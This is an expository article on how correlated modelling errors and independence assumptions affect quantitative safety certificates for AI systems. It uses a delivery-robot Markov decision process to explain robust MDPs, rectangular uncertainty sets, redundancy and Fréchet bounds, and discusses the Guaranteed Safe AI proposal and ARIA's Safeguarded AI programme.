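# Correlated Model Errors and Independence Assumptions in AI Safety Guarantees

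## Safety guarantees and the model errors they allow for

A quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system will cause a given kind of harm with at most a given probability, for instance on no more than one trip in a thousand. A guarantee with a proof or calculation that an outsider can check is called a safety certificate. The proof is about a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions, because nobody can prove such a guarantee about the world directly. The guarantee therefore holds in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. To allow for errors in the model, researchers let its numbers vary within limits and prove the bound for every version of the model inside those limits.

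How much model error a safety guarantee must allow for depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Many calculations treat errors in different parts of a model, or failures of different safeguards, as independent. But the same few people usually build all the parts, with the same simulator and the same beliefs about the world, so one false belief can make many estimates wrong at once. The true probability of harm may then be well above the certified one. In some calculations, assuming independence does no harm or even overstates the risk, so it matters exactly where the assumption is used.

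### A robot beside a stairwell

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels down a corridor to a lift, which is its goal. The last ten metres run beside an open stairwell, which is the hazard. We divide this stretch into ten one-metre cells. In each cell, the robot can drive slowly or fast, and it may slip and fall down the stairs.

The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the ten cells, the lift, the stairwell), a set of actions (slow, fast) and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), explains that "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. They don't depend on where the robot was a minute ago, or on anything about the corridor that the list of states leaves out.

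A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Together with the transition probabilities it determines the probability of harm, here the chance that the robot ever enters the stairwell. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the slip probabilities in the ten cells, at whatever speeds the policy picks, the probability of harm is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

This multiplication is valid because the Markov assumption allows slips in different cells to be treated as independent once the slip probabilities are known. The problem comes from errors in the probabilities themselves.

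Suppose the developers simulate 10,000 passes through each cell at each speed and count 10 slips per cell at low speed and 40 at high speed. The estimated slip probabilities, 0.001 and 0.004, make up the nominal model, which is the developers' single best guess. Under this model, a robot falls on 1.0% of trips if it always drives slowly and 3.9% if it always drives fast.

Ten slips in 10,000 passes fit a true rate of 0.001, but they would be unsurprising at 0.0007 or 0.0015 too. So the developers replace each estimate with an interval. The uncertainty set is the collection of all transition probabilities that the certificate treats as possible; Grand-Clément describes it as holding every value that is plausible given the data. For a given policy, the worst-case value is the highest probability of harm that any model in the set yields. A robust policy makes that worst case as small as it can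 be. Writing H(π, P) for the probability of harm under policy π and transition probabilities P, the developers want

min over π of max over P in the uncertainty set of H(π, P).

Most of the literature maximises a reward instead, which reverses the signs. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the inner step as a move by an opponent, "nature", who picks the worst probabilities that the set permits.

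The width of the intervals depends on the coverage the developers want, which is the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities. The usual method, described in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), keeps the probability that any interval misses its true value to at most δ by allowing each interval to miss with probability at most δ divided by the number of unknown transition probabilities. The robot has twenty unknown slip probabilities, one for each cell and speed. For 95% coverage, each interval may miss with probability at most 0.25%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for counts of this kind, runs from about 0.0003 to 0.0024 for a slow cell. If all ten cells are at the top of their intervals, the slow robot falls on 2.4% of trips.

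The complete certificate is therefore that, with 95% confidence, a robot that drives slowly falls on at most 2.4% of trips. The 95% confidence means that if the developers repeated the whole exercise many times with new data, at least 95 in 100 of the resulting sets would contain the true values. If a set does not contain them, the certificate based on it gives no bound.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

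*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes holding advanced AI systems to this kind of standard. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; for the robot, this is the MDP with its uncertainty set. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, such as "the robot enters the stairwell on at most 2.5% of trips". The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof that others can audit. The AI system may remain a black box, since the guarantee comes from these three parts.

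Their case against relying on tests alone uses an example of a correlated error. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But human drivers may get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The inference may then fail, because this one change in behaviour would invalidate the evidence from every junction on the route.

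A world model can go wrong in the same way, and Dalrymple and colleagues require designers to represent their uncertainty about each part of it. They accept a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. For human behaviour, which is hard to predict and harder to explain, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each one. They also want monitors that compare the model with what happens during operation, and a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state when the two don't match.

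A footnote calculates that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, then the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 99%. The formula doesn't require errors to be independent if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, but the main difficulty is knowing ε.

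Critics may object that the world is too complicated for any world model to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, any of which could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right for beliefs that somebody thought to write down, but a world model helps less with beliefs so ordinary that nobody on the team noticed holding them.

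The best-funded attempt to build the tools has since changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, started a programme in mid-2024 that now has a budget of £59 million and runs to the end of 2027. Its original aims were to show frontier AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the agency had dropped the machine-learning part because general-purpose models were improving so fast that the needed abilities would probably arrive without it. The £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page in 2026, shows that a planned second phase of applications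 in physical systems was also cut. Cybersecurity replaced it, and ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Some of the older theory work continues, including an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents that ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan still aims to cover power grids, transport and medical devices once the tools mature. A proof about a firewall needs a much smaber world model than a proof about a power grid, so the turn to software probably postpones the worst of the modelling problem without removing it. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend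 on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. The planned modelling language is meant to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which only lists them. The robot's uncertainty set is Knightian because it gives a range for each cell but no probabilities for the values in that range.

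Other researchers want the AI systems themselves to learn the models. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic version of it that a verifier can use. It cites existing methods for measuring the error such an abstraction introduces.

### Noise, local mistakes and misconceptions

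The robot's certificate allows for one kind of error, sampling noise. Estimates from a finite number of passes are slightly too high in some cells and slightly too low in others, and more passes reduce this error. A million passes per cell at each speed, with 1,000 slips in each slow cell, would narrow the interval to roughly 0.0009 to 0.0011 and lower the certified bound from 2.4% to 1.1%.

More data from the same simulator reduces noise but will not reveal a wrong value at one state. Suppose the simulator lacks a loose tile in the seventh cell, where the true slip probability is 0.01, ten times the estimate. The uncertainty set no longer contains the truth. Yet the slow robot's true probability of harm is only 1.9%, because the other nine cells are as safe as the developers thought. The original bound of 2.4% still holds because the allowance for noise in ten cells happens to exceed the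 added risk from one bad tile.

A misconception is a single false assumption used to model many states, which makes the model wrong about all of them. The simplest case is a simulator with the wrong friction everywhere. The developers set it for rubber wheels on dry concrete, but the building has polished stone. The slip probability is therefore 0.01 in all ten cells, and the slow robot falls on 9.6% of trips, four times the certified bound. Each slip probability is off by the same factor as the one for the loose tile, but here all ten are off in the same direction.

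More simulation makes this worse. After a million passes per cell, the certificate would give a fall rate of 1.1%, with the same 95% confidence and a narrower interval around the same wrong value, while the real robot would still fall on 9.6% of its trips. A runtime monitor might help if it measured wheel slip directly. A monitor that only counted falls would detect nothing until the robot fell down the stairs, which would take about ten trips on average.

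The other case is a state description that omits a relevant variable. Suppose the average slip probability in every slow cell is 0.001, as estimated, but cleaners mop the corridor one day in ten. The slip probability is 0.0001 on dry days and 0.0091 on wet days. The state records the robot's position but not whether the floor is wet, so the probabilities for the next state depend on something outside the model, and the Markov assumption fails. The robot still falls on about 1% of trips averaged over all days, but on wet days it falls on 8.7%. If the certificate is read as applying to each day's trip, it badly understates the risk one day in ten. If the cleaners start to mop every morning, the certificate no longer holds even on average.

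Checking average accuracy would not have caught this. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since an error in the state or the dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a self-driving car that engineers validated under particular conditions and that later meets worse visibility or road surfaces beyond the expected limits. Zou notes that the operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds of current predictive models are often not part of the model itself. The robot's developers could fix their model by adding "wet" and "dry" to the list of states, but they would first have to anticipate that someone might mop the floor.

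### Where independence enters

Independence assumptions can enter a certificate like the robot's at four points, one of which is the shape of the uncertainty set. The developers gave each cell its own interval and let the cells vary independently, a property called rectangularity. Schnitzer and colleagues observe that most methods for learning such sets do the same, even when the transitions depend on a common failure probability or a condition of the whole environment.

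The 95% confidence attached to the set accounts for sampling error in the 200,000 simulated passes. It does not account for the chance that the simulator itself is wrong, which all twenty intervals share.

A third kind of guarantee assumes a limit on how many states the model gets wrong. The developers may think it too pessimistic to assume that all ten cells are at their worst, and plan for at most two bad ones. If each cell independently has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, the probability that three or more are wrong is about one in 9,000. If all ten instead rest on a single belief that has a 1% chance of being false, that probability rises to one in 100.

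The last is multiplying failure probabilities across safety layers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent. Their examples are a car's lidar, cameras and radar, and a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. If the robot has an emergency brake that misses one slip in a hundred, the certified 2.4% seems to drop to about one fall in 4,000 trips. But if the engineers tuned the brake for dry concrete too, it may fail on the same polished floor that makes the robot slip.

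## When correlation weakens a guarantee and when it does not

Two events A and B are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then P(A) × P(B). If they happen together more often than that, they are positively correlated. Positive correlation between failures raises the risk when several failures have to coincide to cause harm, and lowers it when one failure is enough.

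### How a shared cause correlates failures

Suppose two delivery robots pass through the same cell on the same day, in the corridor that cleaners mop one day in ten. Once we know whether the floor is wet, learning that one robot slipped doesn't change the probability that the other did, so the slips are conditionally independent. Someone who doesn't know about the mopping will still find them correlated. Each robot slips with an average probability of 0.001, so if the slips were independent, the probability of both robots slipping would be one in a million. With the earlier slip probabilities of 0.0091 on wet days and 0.0001 on dry days, the actual probability is 0.1 × 0.0091² + 0.9 × 0.0001², or about 8.3 in a million.

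In general, suppose a condition with probability c raises the failure probability of one component by d₁ and that of another by d₂, and the failures are otherwise independent. Then

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + c(1 − c)d₁d₂.

The last term is positive if the condition makes both components worse, and negative if it makes one worse and the other better. For example, darkness might make a camera worse but improve a depth sensor that bright sunlight interferes with.

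The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that we can also infer a common cause from a correlation. His principle, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2012), is that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent. An engineer who sees two safeguards fail together more often than they would if they were independent should therefore look for something they share.

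Mopping comes and goes, so a long enough record of slips would show the correlation it causes. A false belief about the floor is different because whether the corridor is polished stone doesn't change between trips. Here c is the probability that an assessor gives to the belief being false, and the correlation is between the assessor's uncertainties about different cells. No record of simulated trips would show this correlation, because the simulator has the same floor on every trip.

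### When one failure is enough

In reliability engineering, a series system fails if any one of its components fails, as a chain does when one link breaks. The robot's ten cells beside the stairwell form a series system because a slip in any one of them is enough to cause harm. In a parallel system, harm occurs only if every component fails, for example if the robot slips and its emergency brake also fails.

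Take 100 parts that each fail with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63. If they are perfectly correlated, either all 100 parts fail or none does, and the probability of at least one failure is only 0.01. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but perfect correlation packs them all into one occasion in a hundred. For a guarantee that needs every part to work, this is a large improvement. The advantage disappears as harm comes to require more simultaneous failures:

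| Harm requires | Probability if independent | Probability if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 failure | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| at least 3 failures | 0.079 | 0.01 |
| at least 5 failures | 0.0034 | 0.01 |
| at least 10 failures | 0.00000008 | 0.01 |
| all 100 failures | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.01 |

Correlation helps the robot only slightly. With mopping one day in ten, the robot falls on 0.96% of trips, averaged over all days. If slips were independent with the same average probability, it would fall on 1.00% of trips.

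This benefit does not protect a certificate whose individual probabilities are wrong. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the floor is polished stone, which would raise the slip probability in every cell from 0.001 to 0.01. The average slip probability per cell is then 0.0019. Treating the ten cells as independent at that value gives a fall risk of 1.88%, slightly above the correct figure of 1.85%, so the independence assumption errs on the safe side. Developers who never considered polished stone would calculate 1.00%. In a series system, the danger is therefore leaving the shared cause out of the individual probabilities, while multiplying them afterwards does little harm.

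### When every layer must fail

Correlation does far more damage to redundant safety layers. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, explain a formula that Lucas proposed in 1995. Score each layer 1 if it fails and 0 if it works, and let ρ be the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two scores. If both layers fail with the same probability p, each score has variance p(1 − p), and rearranging the definition of ρ gives

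P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0, both layers fail together once in 10,000 demands. With ρ = 0.1, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109, about 11 times as high. The gap in the guarantee is this ratio of the failure probability, with shared causes counted, to the probability stated in the certificate. The second layer now fails in 10.9% of the cases where the first has failed, instead of 1%. Nuclear engineers make a similar correction with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that also make its partners fail.

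If two layers each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, joint failure is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p times as likely as independence implies. For a fixed positive ρ, this ratio grows as the layers become more reliable. It is about 100 when ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.001. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 would make joint failure 100 times rarer if the layers were independent, but only about 11 times rarer with a correlation of 0.1.

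The same two components in series would hardly notice the correlation. For any two events,

P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B),

so whatever correlation adds to the chance of a double failure, it takes from the chance of at least one. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) proves the corresponding result for component lifetimes: in a two-component system, wrongly assuming independence produces errors of opposite sign in series and in parallel. The shift is 0.00099 in both cases when p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. It lowers the chance of at least one failure from 0.0199 to 0.0189, a fall of 5%, while it multiplies the chance of a double failure by 11.

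The correlation coefficient between two layers' failures can also look moderate when the failures are as strongly correlated as they can be. Ferson and colleagues point out that two events with different probabilities cannot reach a correlation of 1. If one layer fails with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.001, the highest possible value of ρ is about 0.31. At that value, the better layer fails only when the weaker one does too, so the weaker layer adds no protection.

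Designers cannot expect much help from negative correlation either. For two layers that each fail with probability p = 0.01, the lowest possible ρ is about −0.01, at which they never fail together. Compared with independence, that would remove one double failure in 10,000, whereas positive correlation can add up to 99.

### Bounds for an unknown dependence

Often nobody knows how failures depend on one another. The individual probabilities still limit what can happen, through inequalities that Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935. For n components with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

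max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The upper limit on the first line holds because the components cannot all fail at once more often than the most reliable one fails. The upper limit on the second line is the union bound. Adding the probabilities counts any occasion with several failures more than once, so the sum can be too high but never too low. No tighter limits are possible without more information about the dependence.

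When the individual probabilities are small, the union bound is only slightly higher than the probability calculated under independence. For ten cells with slip probabilities of 0.001, the union bound is 0.01, and the probability under independence is 0.00996. A certificate for a series system can therefore drop the independence assumption and still give nearly the same guarantee, as the robot's developers did when they divided the allowed 5% chance of a miss equally among their twenty confidence intervals. The bound becomes useless only when the sum approaches 1, as it does for the 100 parts above, where it has to cover the case in which exactly one part fails every time.

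In a parallel system, assuming independence gives a risk estimate near the bottom of the possible range. Suppose the robot slips on 2.4% of trips and its brake is not working on 1% of them. The Fréchet limits on the probability that both happen on the same trip are 0 and 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.024%, so the true risk could be up to about 42 times as high. A developer who is sure that the two failures are not negatively correlated can raise the lower limit to 0.024%, but the upper limit stays at 1%.

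Knowing that the dependence is not negative is more useful for a series system of two components. The failure probability calculated under independence is then an upper limit, so assuming independence is safe. Ferson and colleagues suggest that a shared history of manufacture and repair may justify ruling out negative dependence.

With three or more components, checking every pair is not enough. For example, three components might have four equally likely outcomes: only the first fails, only the second fails, only the third fails, or all three fail. Each component fails half the time and every pair is independent, yet at least one component always fails, compared with 87.5% of the time under full independence. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) notes that, for an arbitrary joint distribution, a system with dependent failures can be more or less reliable than one with independent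 failures. The direction is fixed if the failures are conditionally independent given one shared cause and that cause makes every component more likely to fail, as the wet floor does.

Ferson and colleagues want analysts to start with the Fréchet limits and narrow them only as evidence comes in. Analysts usually start by assuming independence and look for reasons to depart from it. Starting with the Fréchet limits seems right for a safety certificate, but it gives developers no credit for adding a second layer as good as the first, or even a tenth. To get credit for redundancy, they have to show why the layers would not fail for the same reason.

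### Random errors cancel and a shared bias adds up

Like failures, errors in the estimates behind a certificate can be correlated. This correlation affects how far the total may be from the truth.

Suppose a certificate adds up estimates for 100 states, each with an error of standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, and much of the error cancels. The variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of √100 × σ, or 10σ. If all the estimates share one error, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is 100σ. Between these extremes, n errors with correlation ρ between every pair give a total with variance

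nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 100 states and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the summed error is 33σ, more than three times what it would be if the errors were independent. The standard deviation of the average error shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows if the errors are independent, but with ρ = 0.1 it never falls below about 0.32σ.

Metrologists, who study measurement, have long considered it a standard mistake to treat correlated errors as independent. JCGM (2008), the international committee behind the main guide to measurement uncertainty, gives the example of a technician who calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor and connects them in series. The reference resistor's own value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the chain. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the reference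 shifts every resistor by the same amount.

JCGM applies conditional independence by making the shared influence a separate quantity in the calculation. If one thermometer supplies several temperature corrections, the analyst enters its calibration as an input with its own uncertainty, and the remaining inputs are no longer correlated.

The robot's fall risk, estimated at 1.0%, is roughly the sum of ten slip probabilities, one for each cell. Each estimate comes from 10 simulated slips, so sampling noise gives it a standard deviation of about 0.032 percentage points. Because the developers simulated each cell separately, these errors are independent, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If a badly chosen friction value instead shifted every estimate by 0.032 points in the same direction, the sum would be off by 0.32 points.

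This is consistent with the earlier result that correlation helps a series system, because the two results concern different claims. If a certificate states the average probability of a fall, correlation between the cells leaves that probability almost unchanged or lowers it slightly. If the certificate states with 95% confidence that the probability is below some limit, correlated estimation errors matter a great deal, because they make it more likely that the true total is far above the estimate.

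### Uncorrelated errors that still produce joint failures

Two sensors can fail together even if the measured correlation between their errors is close to zero.

Suppose two sensors each measure the robot's distance from the stairwell once per trip. In clear air their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. On one trip in a hundred, dust raises this to 10 cm. The robot drives over the edge if both sensors overestimate the distance by more than 5 cm. Dust makes the errors larger without pushing them in the same direction, so the correlation between them is zero.

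Each sensor overestimates by more than 5 cm on 31% of dusty trips and almost never otherwise, which comes to 0.31% of all trips. Because dust affects both sensors on the same trips, they fail together about once in 1,050 trips, rather than the once in 105,000 that multiplying their failure rates would suggest. The correlation between the failures is 0.31 even though the correlation between the errors is zero, and the ρ in the two-layer formula has to be the correlation between the failures. A test of 1,000 trips would include about ten dusty ones and would still have a 39% chance of showing no joint failure.

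Statisticians call this pattern tail dependence and measure it by the probability that one variable is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever more extreme values. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives formulas for two common models. In the Gaussian model, built from the normal distribution, tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. In the Student t model, a shared random factor scales both variables together, much as the dust does. Tail dependence is then positive even at zero correlation, where the formula gives about 8% with four degrees of freedom (a setting that makes extremes fairly frequent). An analyst who fits a Gaussian model has therefore assumed that joint extremes become negligible, whatever the data show about ordinary days. *Transport Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2020) notes that critics name this assumption as a leading cause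 of the 2008 subprime crisis.

Ferson and colleagues trace the belief that analysts can ignore small correlations to a 1992 paper by Smith and colleagues on estimates of averages, where small correlations often do make little difference. Ferson and colleagues complain that others have applied the result far beyond that case. They also computed the range of possible distributions for the sum of two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25, with and without the knowledge that the correlation was zero. That knowledge did not narrow the range at all in the tails.

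When there are more than two layers, even the correlation between failures is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose five layers each fail with probability 0.01, with a correlation of about 0.1 between every pair. A condition that occurs on one demand in 100 and makes each layer fail 32% of the time could produce this correlation, and all five layers would then fail together about once in 28,000 demands. A condition that occurs on one demand in 1,000 and disables every layer could also produce it, but all five would then fail together once in 1,000 demands. To tell these cases apart, the developers would need to know what happens to all five layers under the rare condition.

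## Rectangular uncertainty sets and what they assume

The delivery robot's uncertainty set is rectangular, because the value in one cell puts no limit on the value in another. Suilen and colleagues describe this property as independence between states. "Independence" here refers to which combinations of values the set contains, not to whether modelling errors are independent. A rectangular set contains every combination, including those in which all the states are wrong at once, so a certificate based on one can account for the damage that a single misconception does across many states.

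### Rectangular and coupled sets

A model of the robot's world has one list of probabilities for each state s and action a, giving the chance of moving to each possible next state. Call this list a row, P(s, a). An uncertainty set U is (s,a)-rectangular if nature, the imagined opponent who picks the worst model, can choose each row from its own set U(s, a) without regard to the others. In symbols, U is a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations with one element from each factor:

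U = ∏ U(s, a), over all states s and actions a.

The robot's twenty separate intervals form such a set.

A set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only, U = ∏ U(s). The rows for different actions in one state may then restrict one another, but rows in different states may not. Suppose the developers know that driving fast makes a slip exactly four times as likely as driving slowly does in the same cell. One unknown number per cell then determines both rows, so the set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. If a single friction value determined the slip probabilities in all ten cells, the set would be coupled.

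Grand-Clément gives a quick check and an exact test for s-rectangularity. The quick check is that no unknown parameter appears in the rows of two different states and no constraint links those rows. Under the exact test, a set is s-rectangular if, for any two models in it, it also contains every model that copies the rows of some states from one and the rows of the remaining states from the other.

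Any coupled set has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The hull contains every combination of one row per state, where each row occurs at that state somewhere in the coupled set. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give a minimal example in which two states share one unknown row w from a set W. The coupled set contains only the pairs (w, w), while its hull contains every pair (w₁, w₂) with w₁ and w₂ in W. If a single number describes w, the coupled set is the diagonal of a square and the hull is the whole square.

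### The robust Bellman equation

The robot's probability of harm depends on all ten slip probabilities, but for a rectangular set, the problem of finding its maximum splits into one small problem per state.

Let V(s) be the highest probability, over all models in U, that a robot starting in state s ever enters the stairwell. By definition V is 1 at the stairwell and 0 at the lift. If U is (s,a)-rectangular and the policy takes action π(s) in state s, then everywhere else

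V(s) = max over p in U(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′)V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. To find the best policy as well, the developers also minimise over actions:

V(s) = min over a of max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′).

This is the robust Bellman equation, written for a harm to be minimised. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form without the inner maximum.

In cell i, the robot either falls, with probability pᵢ, or moves on to cell i + 1, so for a slow robot

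V(i) = max over pᵢ of [pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)V(i + 1)].

The bracket grows with pᵢ, so the worst case is always the top of the interval, 0.0024. Working back from the lift gives V(10) = 0.0024, then V(9) = 0.0024 + 0.9976 × 0.0024, or about 0.0048, and finally V(1) of about 0.024, which is the 2.4% on the certificate.

When a row has more than two outcomes, nature can't always push every bad one to its upper limit, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suilen and colleagues describe a simple procedure for intervals. Suppose the probability that the robot falls from a given cell is between 0.001 and 0.003, that it rolls back one cell is between 0.02 and 0.05, and that it advances is between 0.94 and 0.98. The procedure starts all three at their lower limits, which add up to 0.961, then hands out the missing 0.039, worst outcome first. Falling gets 0.002, which brings it to its limit of 0.003.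 Rolling back, which makes the robot cross a dangerous cell again, gets 0.03 and reaches its limit of 0.05. The remaining 0.007 goes to advancing.

The proof that these separate maximisations give the right answer has two steps. For a fixed policy and any model P in U, let hₙ(s) be the probability of harm within n steps under P, and let Vₙ(s) be the result of applying the robust equation n times, starting from zero everywhere except the stairwell. Each application takes a maximum over a set of rows that includes P's row, so Vₙ(s) is at least hₙ(s). This holds for every n, so no model in U can give a higher probability of harm than V.

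The second step is to show that under some model in U, the robot's probability of harm is exactly V. If U is a product, it contains the model that combines the worst row at each state, and this model gives that probability. This completes the proof for a robot that crosses each cell once. For systems that can revisit states, Grand-Clément discounts later rewards at a fixed rate, which guarantees that applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single solution.

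Only the second step uses rectangularity. In a coupled set, the worst rows at two states may belong to different models, and the set may contain no model that combines them. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion then gives the exact worst case for the rectangular hull. Because the hull contains the coupled set, the result is still a valid bound for every model in the coupled set, though it may be looser than necessary.

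For an s-rectangular set, the equation changes slightly because a policy may do better by choosing at random. Suppose a cell has a left and a right lane and one slippery patch that may lie anywhere across them. The slip probability is x on the left and 0.02 − x on the right, for some x between 0 and 0.02. A robot that always takes the same lane can only guarantee a slip probability of at most 2%. A robot that tosses a coin slips with probability ½x + ½(0.02 − x), which is 1% whatever x is. This guarantee assumes that x does not depend on how the coin fell. Suilen and colleagues point out that authors often leave this assumption unstated. An (s,a)-rectangular set would allow 2% in both lanes at once, so tossing a coin would not improve the guarantee.

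### Why general coupled sets are hard

A safety certificate usually concerns an already chosen policy, so the developers only have to find its worst case. This task, called policy evaluation, is useful by itself. For example, Grand-Clément and colleagues mention a study that used it to compare the worst-case costs of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening. If a rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its models, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For coupled sets in general, the task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

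Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the classic puzzle of whether a map of n cities and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every city exactly once. The proof treats each city as a state with no choice of action, and gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the home city, discounted by a factor γ per step. Nature sets the probability of taking each road so as to keep the traveller away from home. The only added constraint is that the probabilities on the roads into each city must sum to 1, just as those on the roads out do. This couples the states, because the more probability one city puts on a road, the less is left for other roads into the same destination.

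Under the constraint, the average time between visits home can't exceed n steps, so the total reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach this minimum only if the traveller returns after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through all n cities. An algorithm that computed the worst case quickly for every such set would also solve the puzzle quickly. Computing the worst case is hard even though the set is convex and has flat sides.

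Replacing the set with its rectangular hull makes the problem easy but changes the answer. With three cities, roads in both directions between every pair, and γ = 0.9, the coupled worst case is a tour of all three, with a total reward of 1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 3.7. In the hull, nature can send the traveller from home to the second city and then back and forth between the second and third for ever, so the total reward is just the 1 earned at the starting position.

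Researchers have found coupled sets that avoid the hardness, including some in which the states share a few underlying factors. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, among closed convex sets, only rectangular ones let the recursion give the exact worst case of every policy for all rewards, discount rates and starting points.

### Where the condition came from

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, which used what are now called (s,a)-rectangular sets. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the robust Bellman equation for these sets, with fast algorithms for several common shapes. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory in 2013 to sets they named s-rectangular. They also showed that the best policy for such a set may have to randomise, and that the problem is intractable for general sets.

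Goyal and Grand-Clement credit the idea of s-rectangular sets to the economists Epstein and Schneider, who in 2003 were studying ambiguity, where people can't settle on one probability for an event. In their theory, a cautious person holds a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them. Such a person may make a plan in the morning and want to abandon it in the afternoon, even though nothing unexpected has happened, because the worst distribution for the whole plan may not be the worst for the part that remains. Rectangularity removes this conflict and, in both fields, lets people work backwards through a decision one step at a time. That is a good reason to use it, but it isn't evidence about how modelling errors arise.

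### Does a rectangular set assume independent errors?

The objection to rectangular sets is that they assume errors in different states are independent, but real modelling errors are often correlated, so a bound computed from a rectangular set understates the risk.

The premise about real errors is true, but the one about rectangular sets confuses two meanings of independence. In probability theory, independence concerns how likely different combinations are, and a rectangular set attaches no likelihoods to its members. Grand-Clément notes that if several random quantities are independent, the combinations that can occur form a rectangular set. The reverse is not true. Suppose the slip probabilities of two cells are equal in 999 buildings out of 1,000 and unrelated in the remaining one. They are almost perfectly correlated, yet every combination can occur. A developer who draws a rectangle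 around the possible values therefore makes no claim about their correlation.

The conclusion doesn't follow either. If P* is the true model and it lies in U, then

H(π, P*) ≤ max over P in U of H(π, P),

because the true model is one of those over which the maximum runs. No step of this argument mentions the probability of any error. If the truth varies from building to building, with errors correlated in any way at all, the bound still holds in each building whose true model lies in U. The robot's 2.4% comes from the model in which all ten cells are at the top of their intervals together, so the calculation already includes the most strongly correlated error that the intervals permit.

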